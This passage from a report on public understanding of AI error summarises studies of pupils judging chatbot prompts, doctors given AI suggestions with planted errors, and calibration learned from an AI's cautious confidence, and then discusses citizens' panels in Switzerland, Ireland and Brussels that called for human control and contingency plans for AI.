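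Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, which tended to produce poor answers. Workshop pupils accepted 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% for the other pupils. They accepted 74% of the complete questions, close to the others' 79%. After accepting an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at telling good answers from poor ones when judging whether the chatbot was right.

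This is the most encouraging result from teaching, because the pupils became more selective instead of rejecting everything, but it is still tentative. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. A combined measure of how well pupils told complete questions from incomplete ones also showed no clear difference. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which people need to do to catch a plausible but made-up answer.

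Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, including questions on trust, barely changed after the workshop, so a poll might miss an improvement in how people handle AI's mistakes.

AI errors can mislead people even after long training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions that some of the doctors received, and these doctors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than the others. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

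### Learning how sure to be

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether people's confidence in their own judgments becomes better calibrated after they see an AI's confidence. The 300 participants, all novices, looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was cancerous. They judged 100 images with feedback, then practised while seeing the predictions of an AI that was right 94% of the time. Finally, they judged another 120 images with no AI and no feedback.

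The researchers presented the same AI in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw adjusted probabilities that matched its accuracy and so were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only whether the AI classified the cell as cancerous.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Seeing them made people less overconfident, and the typical gap between the probability they gave and the actual share of cancerous cells fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. In all three groups, the share of cells that people classified correctly rose by 3 or 4 points from about 70%, with no clear difference between groups.

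That could still help human oversight, since overconfidence led people in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment to overrule good AI estimates. Reviewers who know the limits of their own judgment might do this less, but the cell experiment did not test whether participants became better at deciding when to overrule an AI.

The result also complicates the advice that an AI should always state its confidence accurately. The adjusted probabilities matched the AI's reliability more closely, but people learned more from the cautious ones. A hospital that uses AI to support decisions and to train staff may need to present the AI's confidence differently for each purpose.

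### Citizens' panels

Citizens' panels, also called juries or assemblies, bring together a small group of people to discuss a policy question in depth and make recommendations. They give participants information and time to think, which people answering opinion polls about AI often lack. Panel members also say directly what rules they want, which participants in the experiments on warnings, labels and teaching were not asked to do.

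EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a citizens' panel organised by EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Forty randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, better public education about AI and traceability measures. The centre says the proposals focus on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control".

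In a separate survey of 734 residents of the region, more people worried about malicious uses of AI (81%) and deepfakes (77%) than about privacy (65%) or job losses (59%), according to the EPFL AI Center. The top two concerns are about people misusing AI, which human review of an AI's decisions would do little to prevent. The assembly may therefore have wanted human control more because of concerns about power and responsibility than about wrong answers, though the survey can't establish what the assembly's 40 members were thinking.

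An Irish citizens' jury on AI in healthcare called for strong regulation and for contingency plans "to address potential failures in AI systems", as reported in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In an open letter, the members described AI as a defining opportunity for Ireland, and they did not conclude that hospitals should avoid it.

Human review may catch a single mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis by an AI, while a contingency plan keeps a hospital running when the whole system fails. The plan works only if the hospital still has staff who can do the job without AI, so the jury's demand is close to the argument that governments should be able to reverse their dependence on AI. People can make this demand without knowing how often the system errs, as long as they think it could fail badly.

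Neither set of recommendations is evidence that learning about AI error increased support for oversight, because the members may have wanted human control or contingency plans before they arrived. Comparing the Swiss assembly with the survey doesn't show whether support increased either, because different people took part and answered different questions. The recommendations also don't show whether members became better at telling when AI is reliable.

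A panel's topic may affect how much its members can learn about AI error. For *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) convened a jury of Brussels residents to discuss using AI to distribute electricity during shortages. Jurors discussing a specific system like this one can ask who would lose power if it made a mistake and how quickly someone could correct the mistake. A panel on AI in general has to divide its time among systems as different as chatbots and medical software.

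Organisers could test whether deliberation changes views by asking panel members the same questions about oversight before and after the meetings, and also asking similar people who did not attend. They could also show both groups some AI outputs and ask which they would rely on. One panel would not be enough, because in a group of 40 each person who changes their mind moves the result by 2.5 percentage points.
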